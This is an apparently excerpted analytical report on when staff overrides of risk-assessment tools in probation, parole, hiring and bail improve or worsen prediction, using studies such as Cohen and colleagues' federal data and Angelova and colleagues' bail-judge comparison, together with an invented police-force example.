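The US federal probation service records both the risk band its tool assigned and the band the officer chose, so researchers can compare how well each predicted new arrests. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, made this comparison for 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Two of the four authors work for the office that administers the federal courts, and one of them, Lowenkamp, helped build the tool, so they had some interest in its performing well.

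Officers using the Post Conviction Risk Assessment score 15 items on criminal history, education and work, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes, for a total between 0 and 18. The total places the person in one of four risk bands: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). An officer who disagrees with the band can move the person to another if a supervisor approves. Under written policy, over-rides should be fairly rare.

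Officers over-rode 27,480 of the ratings, or 10.6 per cent. Slightly more than half of these were policy over-rides, including 12,321 for people with convictions for sex offences. The policy also covers people who are persistently violent, people with severe mental illness and young people with long records. The other 13,228 over-rides were officially discretionary, but in 36 per cent of them the officer gave a reason that the policy covers. A committee that wants to separate the two kinds should therefore check the written reasons as well as the box the officer ticked.

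Nearly all the over-rides were upward. Of the people officers moved out of the low band, 47 per cent went straight to the high band. Cohen and colleagues give the downward moves only as percentages of the over-rides in each band, but readers can easily convert these to approximate numbers and divide them by the eligible cases.

| Tool's band | People in the band | Lowered | Downward over-ride rate |
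|---|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate | 98,100 | 132 | 0.13% |
| Moderate | 57,100 | 89 | 0.16% |
| High | 22,100 | 33 | 0.15% |
| All three | 177,300 | 254 | 0.14% |

The upward rate, worked out the same way, was 11.5 per cent, or 80 times the downward one. An officer who assessed 100 eligible people a year would lower one rating about every seven years. In the invented force, where officers lowered 15 per cent of high-band cases, an officer needed 23 such cases before a record of no downward over-rides became surprising. At the federal rate, an officer would need about 2,600 cases. A federal supervisor could therefore learn nothing from one officer's downward rate, unless perhaps it were well above zero.

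### The officers' reasons

Officers have to justify each discretionary over-ride in writing. Cohen and colleagues sorted the reasons for 11,502 of these over-rides, and an officer could give more than one reason for each.

| Reason | Share of discretionary over-rides |
|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% |
| Mental health | 14.2% |
| Not complying with conditions | 12.4% |
| Violent history or tendencies | 12.4% |
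| History of sex offending | 9.8% |
| Criminal history | 9.6% |
| New to supervision | 9.5% |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% |

Over half of the reasons officers gave repeated something the tool already scores, such as substance abuse or criminal history. Slobogin objects to this double counting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers know the tool includes these factors but think it gives them too little weight. Officers wrote, for example, about long addictions to several drugs and people's failure to get treatment.

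An officer may know something relevant that the score leaves out. For example, the form may record only that someone has a drug problem, while the officer knows that he has overdosed twice since Christmas. But if officers were often right about such details, their over-rides should have improved the predictions.

Some reasons for over-rides have little to do with risk. People who are on location monitoring or owe fines take up a lot of an officer's time, so the officer may raise their risk band to make room for the work. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this is a proper use of an over-ride. If an agency gave officers a separate way to record time-consuming cases, its over-ride figures would be easier to interpret.

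Officers raised the rating in about 98 per cent of discretionary over-rides, so these percentages describe why officers raise ratings and show almost nothing about why they lowered them in the other 250 or so cases.

### What happened to accuracy

Cohen and colleagues checked the ratings against new arrests within two years, excluding arrests only for breaking the rules of supervision. Among the people whose ratings officers changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 for the tool's bands to 0.56 for the officers'. With the tool's bands, the share with a new arrest rose from 7.0 per cent in low to 18.7 in low/moderate and 27.9 in moderate. The tool had placed only 33 of these people in the high band. With the officers' bands, the shares from low to high were 9.7, 7.5, 16.9 and 16.9 per cent, so people the officers rated high were arrested no more often than those they rated moderate.

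The fall varied a great deal with the type of over-ride.

| Type of over-ride | People | AUC, tool's bands | AUC, final bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the overall fall in the AUC comes from the sex offence policy, which put 93 per cent of the people it affected in the high band. The AUC counts a pair of people in the same band as half right, because neither ranks above the other. If everybody is in one band, the AUC is 0.5 whatever they go on to do. Federal policy at the time recommended the highest band for these people while officers investigated them further, so many of the over-rides were precautions and may not have been predictions. The discretionary row is a better measure of officers' judgement, and it also shows a loss,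 but only of 0.04.

Even 0.04 is hard to interpret, because the calculation leaves out everyone whose band stayed the same. Suppose officers find that 100 people, some in the low band and some in the moderate band, have just joined a violent gang. They move all 100 to the high band, and half reoffend. The AUC among the 100 drops to 0.5 because they now share a band, even though the officers have improved the ranking of the whole caseload by moving some very risky people above safer ones.

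A committee should therefore also ask for the AUC across everybody. An earlier study has enough data to calculate this for part of the federal system. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten followed 58,524 people assessed in the first sixteen months of the same period, and gave the share with a new arrest within one year for nearly every combination of original and final band. Those shares imply an AUC of about 0.70 for the tool's bands and 0.67 for the final ones. So the over-rides made the ranking of the whole caseload worse, but by much less than the fall from 0.67 to 0.56 suggests.

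*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), which covered 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people, also concluded that over-rides are frequent and do not improve prediction. In the studies that analysed over-ridden people separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the over-ride and 0.593 after it. This is reasonably strong evidence about over-rides as agencies have used them. But upward over-rides greatly outnumber downward ones in most of this research, so an average over all over-rides provides very little evidence about the downward ones.

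### The few whom officers lowered

Federal officers lowered the ratings of roughly 254 people, 175 of whom ended up in the lowest band. About 135 of the 175 came from the low/moderate band and the other 40 from higher bands. Seventeen of the 175 (9.7 per cent) had a new arrest within two years. If they had been arrested at the same rate as the other over-ridden people who started in the same bands, about 36 would have had a new arrest.

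That looks like good judgement. The 33 people lowered from the high band also did well, as 6 had a new arrest within two years. In the earlier study, 32 per cent of the high-band people whose rating was left unchanged had a new arrest within one year, which would be 10 or 11 out of 33.

This doesn't show whether officers were right to lower these people's ratings. With only 175 people, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 6 to 15 per cent. The comparison group is also odd, because officers had raised the ratings of nearly all the other over-ridden people, many of them under the sex offence policy.

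Cohen and colleagues also compared over-ridden people with others of similar score, age, sex, race and district. They estimate that people lowered to the lowest band had 1.9 times the odds of a new arrest compared with people whose scores placed them there. The strict 99.9 per cent interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 4.86, so the people officers lowered may have been slightly safer than the rest of the lowest band or several times as risky.

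These people's original scores also matter, because the low/moderate band includes scores of both 6 and 9. If officers mostly lowered the ratings of people who scored 6, the tool would already have predicted fewer arrests among them than in the band as a whole, and the officers need not have noticed anything the tool missed. An agency can check this by comparing people whose ratings officers lowered with others who had exactly the same score.

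The earlier study has even fewer cases. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten observe that people whom officers moved to a lower band had new arrests at about that band's rate, but they advise caution because the numbers are small. Of 62 people lowered from low/moderate to low, 4 had a new arrest within a year. The old band's rate would have produced about 7 and the new band's about 2 or 3, so the result is compatible with both. Of the 20 people lowered from moderate to low/moderate, 2 had a new arrest, compared with 4 expected at the old band's rate and 2 at the new band's.

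### Is there a normal rate?

In some samples, staff over-ride ratings downward more often than upward. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 Canadian adults who were on probation or had left custody. The title alludes to the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Staff rated the people in the study with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used tool that allows discretionary over-rides. They over-rode only 237 ratings (6.5 per cent), 144 downward and 93 upward.

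Among the 237, the AUC was lower after the over-rides than before. Guay and Parent also found that upward and downward over-rides produced different results, so the overall fall does not show how each direction affected accuracy. Agencies therefore have good reason to calculate accuracy separately for people whose ratings were raised and people whose ratings were lowered, but few studies have enough downward cases to do so.

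The tool itself does not seem to explain why these staff leaned downward. In Ontario, where staff use a closely related tool, 94.1 per cent of over-rides were upward, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Location does not explain all the variation either. *Betting Against the Odds* covered 15,744 adults in Québec and found that over-rides were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances. But in one metropolitan region of the same province, staff using the youth version of the same family of tools over-rode 32.5 per cent of the ratings for 597 young people, according to Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*.

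Staff in that study raised the risk ratings of 30.3 per cent of the young people and lowered those of about 2 per cent, or roughly 13 people. The over-rides did not improve accuracy. Staff were more likely to raise the ratings of young people who scored badly on criminal history, friends, personality or attitudes, and less likely to lower the ratings of those who scored badly on family circumstances, personality or attitudes. The tool had already counted all of these factors, so staff seem to have given them extra weight, although 13 people are too few to support much of a conclusion about the downward over-rides.

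Over-ride rates can also vary within one system. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied a sample of 11,008 young people from across Ohio. Staff over-rode 7 per cent of ratings overall, but the rate differed between counties using the same tool. The original bands predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant, which isn't surprising because 93 per cent of the ratings were the same in both sets.

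Georgia's parole officers differ even more from the federal pattern. Assamidanov and Powell's working paper *Striking a Balance* (2023) covers 16,140 people released from prison between 2013 and 2015. Officers over-rode the tool in nearly a quarter of cases, about as often downward as upward.

| Study | People | All over-rides | Downward over-rides, as a share of everyone assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
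| Cohen and colleagues, US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| Parent and colleagues, Québec youth | 597 | 32.5% | 2% |
| Guay and Parent, Canadian adults | 3,646 | 6.5% | 4% |
| Assamidanov and Powell, Georgia parole | 16,140 | 24% | 12% |

The last column uses everyone assessed as the denominator, because most of these studies do not report how many people were eligible. A different denominator would not remove the hundredfold gap between the federal system and Georgia.

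There is no normal over-ride rate that a committee could adopt. Cohen and colleagues report that some people who develop and promote tools suggest a ceiling of 10 per cent of assessments and others 2 or 3 per cent, but that nobody has yet worked out an ideal rate from evidence. Over-rides made ratings less accurate both in the federal system, where the rate was almost exactly 10 per cent, and among the staff Guay and Parent studied, whose rate was well below that.

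The right over-ride rate depends on how often the tool misses something important and how well staff can spot it. If a tool ignores health, and 2 per cent of the people in its high band are too ill to commit the offences it predicts, officers who know this should lower the ratings of about 2 per cent of that band for that reason. Another agency's tool may include health, or its caseload may be younger, so it may need fewer of these over-rides. A committee can learn more from a change in its own agency's rate, or a difference between two teams with similar cases, than from any figure in the table.

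### Does supervision spoil the test?

All these studies judge an over-ride by what happened afterwards, but the over-ride may have changed what happened. People in a higher band get more visits, more conditions and often more treatment. If these prevent crime, a justified upward over-ride can look like an error.

Suppose 30 per cent of the invented force's medium-band people reoffend when an officer visits them once a month. The sergeant notices 50 of them who would reoffend at a rate of 50 per cent. She raises them to the high band, and the weekly visits bring their rate down to 30 per cent. In the records, the people she raised reoffended as often as the people she left alone, so her over-rides appear not to have picked out more dangerous people.

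A downward over-ride based on an accurate judgement of risk can look like an error for the same reason. Suppose that 50 per cent of people in the high band reoffend despite weekly visits, and the sergeant picks out 50 people for whom the rate would be only 30 per cent. She moves them to a lower band, and with monthly visits their rate rises to 50 per cent. She was right that they were safer than the rest of the high band, but the records show no difference. Even so, she may have been wrong to lower them, because about ten more of them reoffended as a result. Officers can judge risk well and still increase reoffending by acting on their judgement.

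Cohen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that effective supervision might explain the low arrest rates of the people whom officers moved to higher bands. They answer that 15.0 per cent of the over-ridden people had a new arrest whether they are sorted by the tool's bands or the officers', so in their view the over-rides merely moved the same cases between bands.

This answer doesn't work because both totals count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people. Any arrests that closer supervision prevented would lower both totals equally. The re-shuffling does explain why 16.9 per cent of people in the officers' moderate band had a new arrest, compared with 27.9 per cent in the tool's. The officers had filled that band with people from lower bands, which alone would reduce the rate.

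The earlier federal study is a better test because it records how often officers were in touch with each person, or with people such as the person's employer or family.

| Tool's band and what the officer did | Contacts a month | New arrest within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low, unchanged | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| Low, raised to high | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate, unchanged | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate, raised to high | 3.3 | 10.8% |
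| Moderate, unchanged | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| Moderate, raised to high | 3.7 | 21.0% |
| High, unchanged | 3.3 | 32.0% |

The over-rides changed how officers supervised people. Those whom officers raised from low to high had nearly three times as many contacts as those left in the low band, and about as many as those the tool had rated high. Yet 4.2 per cent of the people officers raised to high had a new arrest, compared with 32.0 per cent of those the tool had rated high. Unless supervision works far better on one group than on the other, the officers were wrong to treat the two groups as equally risky.

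The people the officers raised had almost the same rates as others in their original band. This could be because the officers picked people at random and the extra contacts did nothing, or because they picked somewhat riskier people and the extra contacts cancelled out the difference. The second explanation needs the two effects to match almost perfectly in three separate bands, so the first is more likely.

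But this is not a clean test of officers' judgement either, because about nine in ten of the people raised from low to high were raised under the sex offence policy. Four in five of the low-band people whom the policy affected received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with one in ten of the low-band people whose ratings officers left alone. If there was a difference in risk, the treatment may have cancelled it out.

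Experiments on supervision help here because researchers assigned people to closer or lighter supervision at random, so nobody's judgement of risk affected who got which. Doleac and LaForest (2022) reviewed these trials in *Community Supervision & Public Safety*. In a trial at several US sites, intensive supervision had no effect on new arrests but sent more people to prison for breaking the rules. A trial in Philadelphia also found no effect of intensive probation on later offending. In Los Angeles, intensive probation made no difference to most young people and led to notably worse outcomes for low-risk ones under 15.

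The trial most relevant to downward over-rides, also in Philadelphia, instead gave people lighter supervision than usual. They did not offend more than people on standard probation. A study in Washington State compared people just above and just below two score cut-offs that determined how closely officers supervised them, and found no effect at either.

There are exceptions. In Pennsylvania, LaForest found that people who met their parole officer once a month returned to prison less often than similar people who met theirs every three months or twice a month. The Georgia Department of Community Supervision's research list, *our research*, includes a 2020 study of more than 26,000 people on parole that linked home visits to fewer new arrests. That study was not an experiment, and officers may find it easier to visit people who have a stable home. Still, a home visit may do more good than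 an office appointment.

Together, the trials make it unlikely that officers' judgement was good and a large preventive effect masked this in the federal figures. The trials are less reassuring for a police force, because its high band might bring a curfew or, as with the DASH grading for domestic abuse, a plan by several agencies to protect a victim. Those measures could prevent far more harm than an extra meeting with a probation officer. If they do, a committee should expect the outcomes of downward over-rides to make the officers' judgement look worse than it was.

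### Georgia's parole officers

Assamidanov and Powell set out to measure directly how over-rides affect reoffending. Powell is a director at the Georgia department that supplied the data. The state's tool gives a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The researchers limited their sample to the 8,352 people who scored 5, 6, 8 or 9, the scores on either side of the cut-offs, and checked who had a new arrest within three years.

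The reported totals are 1,254 harsh over-rides and 941 lenient ones. But the breakdown by level of supervision adds up to 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient, and the averages for the whole sample fit only those figures. The labels on the totals have probably been swapped. On the corrected figures, officers lowered the ratings of 20 per cent of the people whose ratings they could have lowered, and raised 14 per cent of those they could have raised.

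Within three years, 62 per cent of people had a new arrest when officers followed the tool, compared with 55 per cent after a harsh over-ride and 63 per cent after a lenient one. Assamidanov and Powell estimate that the rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower after harsh over-rides, depending on which facts about the person they adjust for, and they found no significant change after lenient ones. They conclude that stricter supervision reduces reoffending when officers choose who gets it, and that officers can relax supervision for others and save resources without increasing crime.

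These conclusions depend on the people whose scores were over-ridden being otherwise like the rest. Assamidanov and Powell say they relied on the random assignment of parole officers to people on parole. If assignment were random, any difference in reoffending between people who got a strict officer and people who got a lenient one would be due to the officers.

However, the paper does not explain who assigned the officers or how, and does not check whether different officers supervised similar people. It describes the random assignment as something the research introduced, although the people left prison between 2013 and 2015 and the data come from ordinary records. There is also some reason to doubt that the assignment was random. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context*, Georgia has specialised caseloads capped at 50 people, while an officer's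 ordinary caseload averages 123. Someone with special needs or a very high score would presumably go to a specialised officer.

Randomly assigning people to officers would not have helped much, because the main analysis includes whether each person had an over-ride but not which officer they had. It therefore compares people whose scores officers chose to over-ride with people whose scores they chose not to, and officers do not make that choice at random.

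Looking only at people near a cut-off doesn't solve this problem. Somebody who scores 6 is probably much like somebody who scores 5, so comparing the two fairly tests the effect of the tool's recommendation. But when an officer lowers the rating of one person who scored 6 and not another, the officer usually has a reason, which may also affect whether the person reoffends.

Assamidanov and Powell's checks show that the groups differed. Officers were more likely to over-ride upward for men, people with violent convictions and people on electronic monitoring. The researchers argue that this strengthens their result, because if the people over-ridden upward were more dangerous and still had fewer new arrests, the true benefit of supervision must be larger than it appears.

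That would follow if the people whose ratings officers raised were more likely to be arrested for any crime, but their records suggest they were not. They were about a year older than the people for whom officers followed the tool, and had fewer past arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs, though more for violence. Older people with fewer past arrests tend to have fewer new ones. The outcome was any new arrest, including for petty theft, so officers who worried about rare but serious violence may have raised the ratings of people who were less likely than average to be arrested at all. When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8 points to 6.

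The Georgia result for harsh over-rides could therefore reflect either good or bad judgement by officers. They may have known whom to supervise more closely, and that supervision worked, or they may have raised the ratings of people who were already safer than the tool predicted. The trials of intensive supervision make the second explanation more plausible but don't rule out the first.

The result for downward over-rides is ambiguous in the same way. Officers may have picked safer people, who then reoffended a little more because they were supervised less closely, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Or the people they picked may have been no safer, and the lighter supervision may have made no difference.

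"No significant change" also covers a wider range of results than it seems to. Before adjustments, lenient over-rides went with an estimated rate of new arrests 1.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The 95 per cent range runs from about 1 point lower to nearly 4 points higher. After adjustments for people's backgrounds and conditions of supervision, it runs from about 3 points lower to 1 point higher. "Not significant" means only that both ranges include zero. An increase of 4 points among 1,254 people would be about 50 more people with a new arrest, which many committees would want to know about.

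To show that lenient over-rides are safe, a researcher would have to choose the largest increase that would be too small to matter, then collect enough cases to rule out anything larger. If that increase were 1 point and the true effect were zero, the range would have to shrink to less than half its present width. That would take about 6,800 lenient over-rides and a comparison group to match. The invented force, which lowers the ratings of 45 high-band people a year, would need about 150 years to collect that many over-rides.

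## What does an individual's over-ride rate reveal about their judgement?

The sergeant in the invented force lowered twice as many high-band scores as her colleagues, but her hospital cases explained most of the difference. Suppose instead that she over-rode scores far more often than officers with similar cases. A study of hiring managers suggests that the committee should then worry about her judgement, but a study of bail judges suggests that it could learn almost nothing about her judgement from her over-ride rate.

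### Managers who over-ruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for a simple service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and a formula rated their likely performance green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire anyone. Keeping staff is a serious problem for these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the colours evidently contained useful information.

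A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant ahead of an unhired green one, or a red applicant ahead of an unhired green or yellow one. Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. For example, suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. The largest possible number is 18, which the manager would have reached by hiring three yellows ahead of all six greens. The exception rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22 per cent, which is also the average in the real data. The denominator is like the number of eligible cases in an over-ride rate, since a manager with only green applicants cannot make an exception.

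The study covered 445 managers. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above the average hired people who stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time. The difference held even among managers at the same site with similar applicants.

A shortage of strong green applicants does not seem to explain why some managers had high rates. Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Among those passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicant and yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, though that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output, because in the firms that measured output per hour, managers who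 made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

The study's main weakness is that the firms recorded hires, not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would wrongly appear to have over-ruled the test. But the results held when the researchers kept only hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely to have happened.

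There is decent evidence for treating a high over-ride rate as a warning, but only as a warning. A manager may make many exceptions for a good reason, such as learning things in interviews that the test misses, or for a bad one, such as liking people who share her hobbies. Hoffman and colleagues could tell that bad reasons played a part only because they knew how long the workers stayed.

### The outcomes nobody sees

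In bail, half of that information is missing. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining, the court will find out whether the defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. This problem of selective outcomes is milder in probation, where all outcomes are visible but closer supervision may have changed some of them.

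Suppose two judges, Adeyemi and Brandt, work in different towns. Each sees 100 people whom the tool recommends detaining, and each releases 50 of them.

| | Adeyemi | Brandt | Can the court see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 | no |
| Released and offended | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 | yes |
| Detained, but would have offended | 28 of 50 | 12 of 50 | no |

Adeyemi and Brandt have the same over-ride rate, and 24 per cent of the people each of them released went on to offend. But Adeyemi chose well whom to release, since 56 per cent of the people she detained would have offended, while Brandt chose no better than chance.

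Comparing the released high-band people with people whom the tool recommended releasing does not solve this problem, because it mostly tests whether the tool distinguishes higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. High-band people are riskier to begin with, so even a very good judge will usually release some who are riskier than the average low-band person. If 10 per cent of the low-band people offend, Adeyemi's and Brandt's over-rides both look bad at 24 per cent, and the comparison does not show whether one of them chose better than the other.

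### Accepting more risk, or predicting worse

Even if the court could see every outcome, an over-ride rate would not distinguish between two kinds of disagreement with the tool. Suppose the tool recommends releasing the 80 lowest-scoring people out of every 100, and four more hypothetical judges each over-ride it ten times.

| Judge | Downward over-rides | Upward over-rides | Released | Released and offended | Offences if the court had released the same number, lowest scores first |
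|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10 | 0 | 90 | 11 | 11 |
| Dunne | 0 | 10 | 70 | 6 | 6 |
| Evans | 5 | 5 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Farah | 5 | 5 | 80 | 5 | 8 |

Chen and Dunne agree with the tool about who is riskier than whom, but Chen accepts more risk than the tool's designers did, and Dunne accepts less. They differ on a question of values, whether the liberty of ten more people is worth three more offences, and neither is bad at prediction. If the court dislikes Chen's answer, it should tell her how much risk it will accept, because sending her on a course about risk factors would not help.

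Evans and Farah disagree with the tool about the ranking itself. They have identical over-ride records, five down and five up, but more than twice as many of the people Evans released went on to offend. The comparison in the last column distinguishes them. It holds the number of releases constant, so a judge cannot look better just by detaining more people or worse just by releasing more.

### Sixty-two bail judges

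*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports this comparison for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and a 6 produces a recommendation to detain. Judges over-rode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain (3,142 of 5,863) and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release (3,784 of 31,992).

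The judges' accuracy was easier to measure than a police officer's would be, because the law allows bail judges in the city to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Police may also weigh things like a person's job.

When a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, court records show what share of those released later missed court or were arrested. The researchers needed to know what that share would have been if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. They could not look this up, because judges had detained some of those people.

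Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to work around the problem. Judges work in shifts, and a defendant gets whoever is on duty, so over several years the judges who cover the same shifts see much the same kinds of people. Angelova and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the defendants' recorded characteristics, a check that Assamidanov and Powell did not make for Georgia's parole officers. If one judge detains certain kinds of defendants and another releases them, the second judge's cases show roughly what would have happened if the first judge had released them too.

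Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see 12 per cent of them misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 14 per cent. That is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom judges in fact detained. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores, which gave them the tool's expected result at every release rate from about 70 to 100 per cent. For each judge they then calculated

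misconduct among the people the judge released − expected misconduct if the tool had released the same share.

A positive number means the judge predicted worse than the tool. Extending a line past the data is always a little risky, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far for those groups.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10 per cent did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had released people at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its abstract repeats the 90 and 10 per cent figures but uses "most" instead of "nearly 70 per cent".

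The 90 per cent estimate is fairly reliable. Its standard error is 6 points, and it stayed between about three-quarters and 98 per cent when the researchers changed how they defined misconduct or drew the line. The share from the comparison with chance is much less reliable. Its standard error is 14 points, and it falls to 20 per cent if only missed court dates count as misconduct and rises to 92 per cent if the line is extended differently.

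In the comparison with chance, the researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone, while 15.9 per cent of those it did release misbehaved. As judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply, rather oddly, that only about 9 per cent of the people they detained would have misbehaved, even though those people had higher scores on average. The judges may have been detaining the wrong people. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one point, so the true figure among the detained could be as high as 20 per cent.

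### Over-ride rates did not identify the better judges

A committee would want to know which judges are good and whether over-ride rates can identify them. Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge did worse than the tool. They classed the rest as high-skill, which is a generous label because it would include a judge with an 85 per cent probability of doing worse than the tool.

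High-skill and low-skill judges over-rode at similar rates and in similar cases. At every score, the two groups released almost the same share of people. Among defendants with the same score, both groups were less likely to release someone on probation or parole, by 13 and 15 percentage points, and slightly more likely to release someone facing a drug charge. A committee that had split the over-rides by judge, risk band and offence could not have told the high-skill judges from the low-skill ones.

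The study covered only 62 judges, too few to rule out some connection between over-ride rate and skill. A judge whose over-ride rate was 10 points higher was an estimated 14 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the 95 per cent range runs from 47 points less likely to 18 points more likely. Over-ride rates accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in which group a judge was in, so the rate would be useless for singling out individuals even if the connection were real.

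Measuring each judge's results directly does not solve the problem either. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. If 16 per cent of those released misbehaved, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could easily move a judge's rate by 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the tool.

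Researchers can know that about 90 per cent of judges are worse than the tool without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who tosses each of 62 bent coins twenty times could work out that most of them favour heads, yet be unable to pick out the few that don't.

The differences between judges seem to be real, because they lasted. The researchers estimated each judge's performance separately for the earlier and later halves of their cases. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.64 after adjusting for chance, but only about 0.28 without that adjustment. A committee looking at one judge's record cannot remove the effect of chance from it.

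A police force would have far less evidence. The sergeant lowered 12 high-band cases in a year. If 3 of those 12 people reoffended, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Her cases were also not assigned more or less at random by a rota, since half came through her link with the hospitals.

### Why hiring managers were different

The two studies measured different things. A hiring manager with three jobs to fill has to choose three people, however lenient she is, so her exception rate depends almost entirely on whether she ranks the applicants differently from the test. A bail judge has no quota. Her over-ride rate goes up if she ranks people differently, like Evans and Farah, but also if she wants to release more or fewer people, like Chen and Dunne. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent, so much of the variation in their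 over-rides may have come from how much risk they accepted.

The studies also conflict less than they appear to. In both, the estimate points towards more over-riding going with worse results, and the hiring study had seven times as many decision-makers, which made the link easier to detect. The effect in that study was modest, a 6 or 7 per cent difference in how long people stay. That is worth thousands of pounds to a large employer, but many managers must still have hired well despite high exception rates, or badly despite low ones.

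Police over-rides are more like bail decisions than hiring decisions, because the sergeant doesn't have to keep a fixed number of people in the high band. If a force could visit only 250 high-band people and the tool put 300 there, officers would have to choose which 50 to lower. An officer's choices would then reveal more about how she ranks people, and the hiring result would be more relevant. A committee should find out whether officers are working to a limit, official or unofficial, before it interprets their over-ride rates.

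### What the better judges did differently

If the two groups of judges over-rode equally often and in similar cases, they must have differed in which individuals they picked. Angelova and colleagues think the high-skill judges made better use of information the tool leaves out. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money.

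Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, usually after a different judge had released him. Over their next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. High-skill judges carried on as before. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.064), but a force could easily run the same check. If an officer stops lowering anyone's band for a fortnight after a murder is in the news, her cases probably did not change enough to justify it.

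Judges who were former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. No other personal characteristic was clearly related to skill, and years of experience made no detectable difference. The finding about former police officers is tentative, because the researchers tested about eight characteristics and the result was no longer statistically significant when they considered all of them together.

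This is a reason for a committee to spend less time on individual rates and more on the written justifications. "Lives out of state" and "has started drug treatment" each count as one over-ride, but in this city the second would have been a better sign. Rates can also change without any change in skill. For example, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election follow recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote.

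### Blind review of files

Knowing the outcome can sway a reviewer who reads the justifications. If the reviewer knows that Callum stayed out of trouble after the sergeant lowered his band, her two lines about his broken legs will probably seem convincing. The same lines would look naive if he had burgled another house.

A force can avoid this by hiding the decision and the outcome from reviewers. Suppose it takes the sergeant's 40 high-band files, adds 40 similar ones from her colleagues, and removes the officers' names, the final bands and the outcomes. Two experienced officers from another force then separately review all 80 and mark the people whose band they would lower. If they mark 9 of the 12 people she lowered and only 3 of the 28 she didn't, she is using her discretion much as they would. If they mark 4 of the 12 and 9 of the 28, about a third of each group, either she is noticing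 something they missed or she is mistaken.

The reviewers also have to agree with each other by more than chance. If each of them lowers 30 per cent of files at random, they will both lower 9 per cent and both leave 49 per cent, so they will agree on 58 per cent of the files without having read any of them. Statisticians usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

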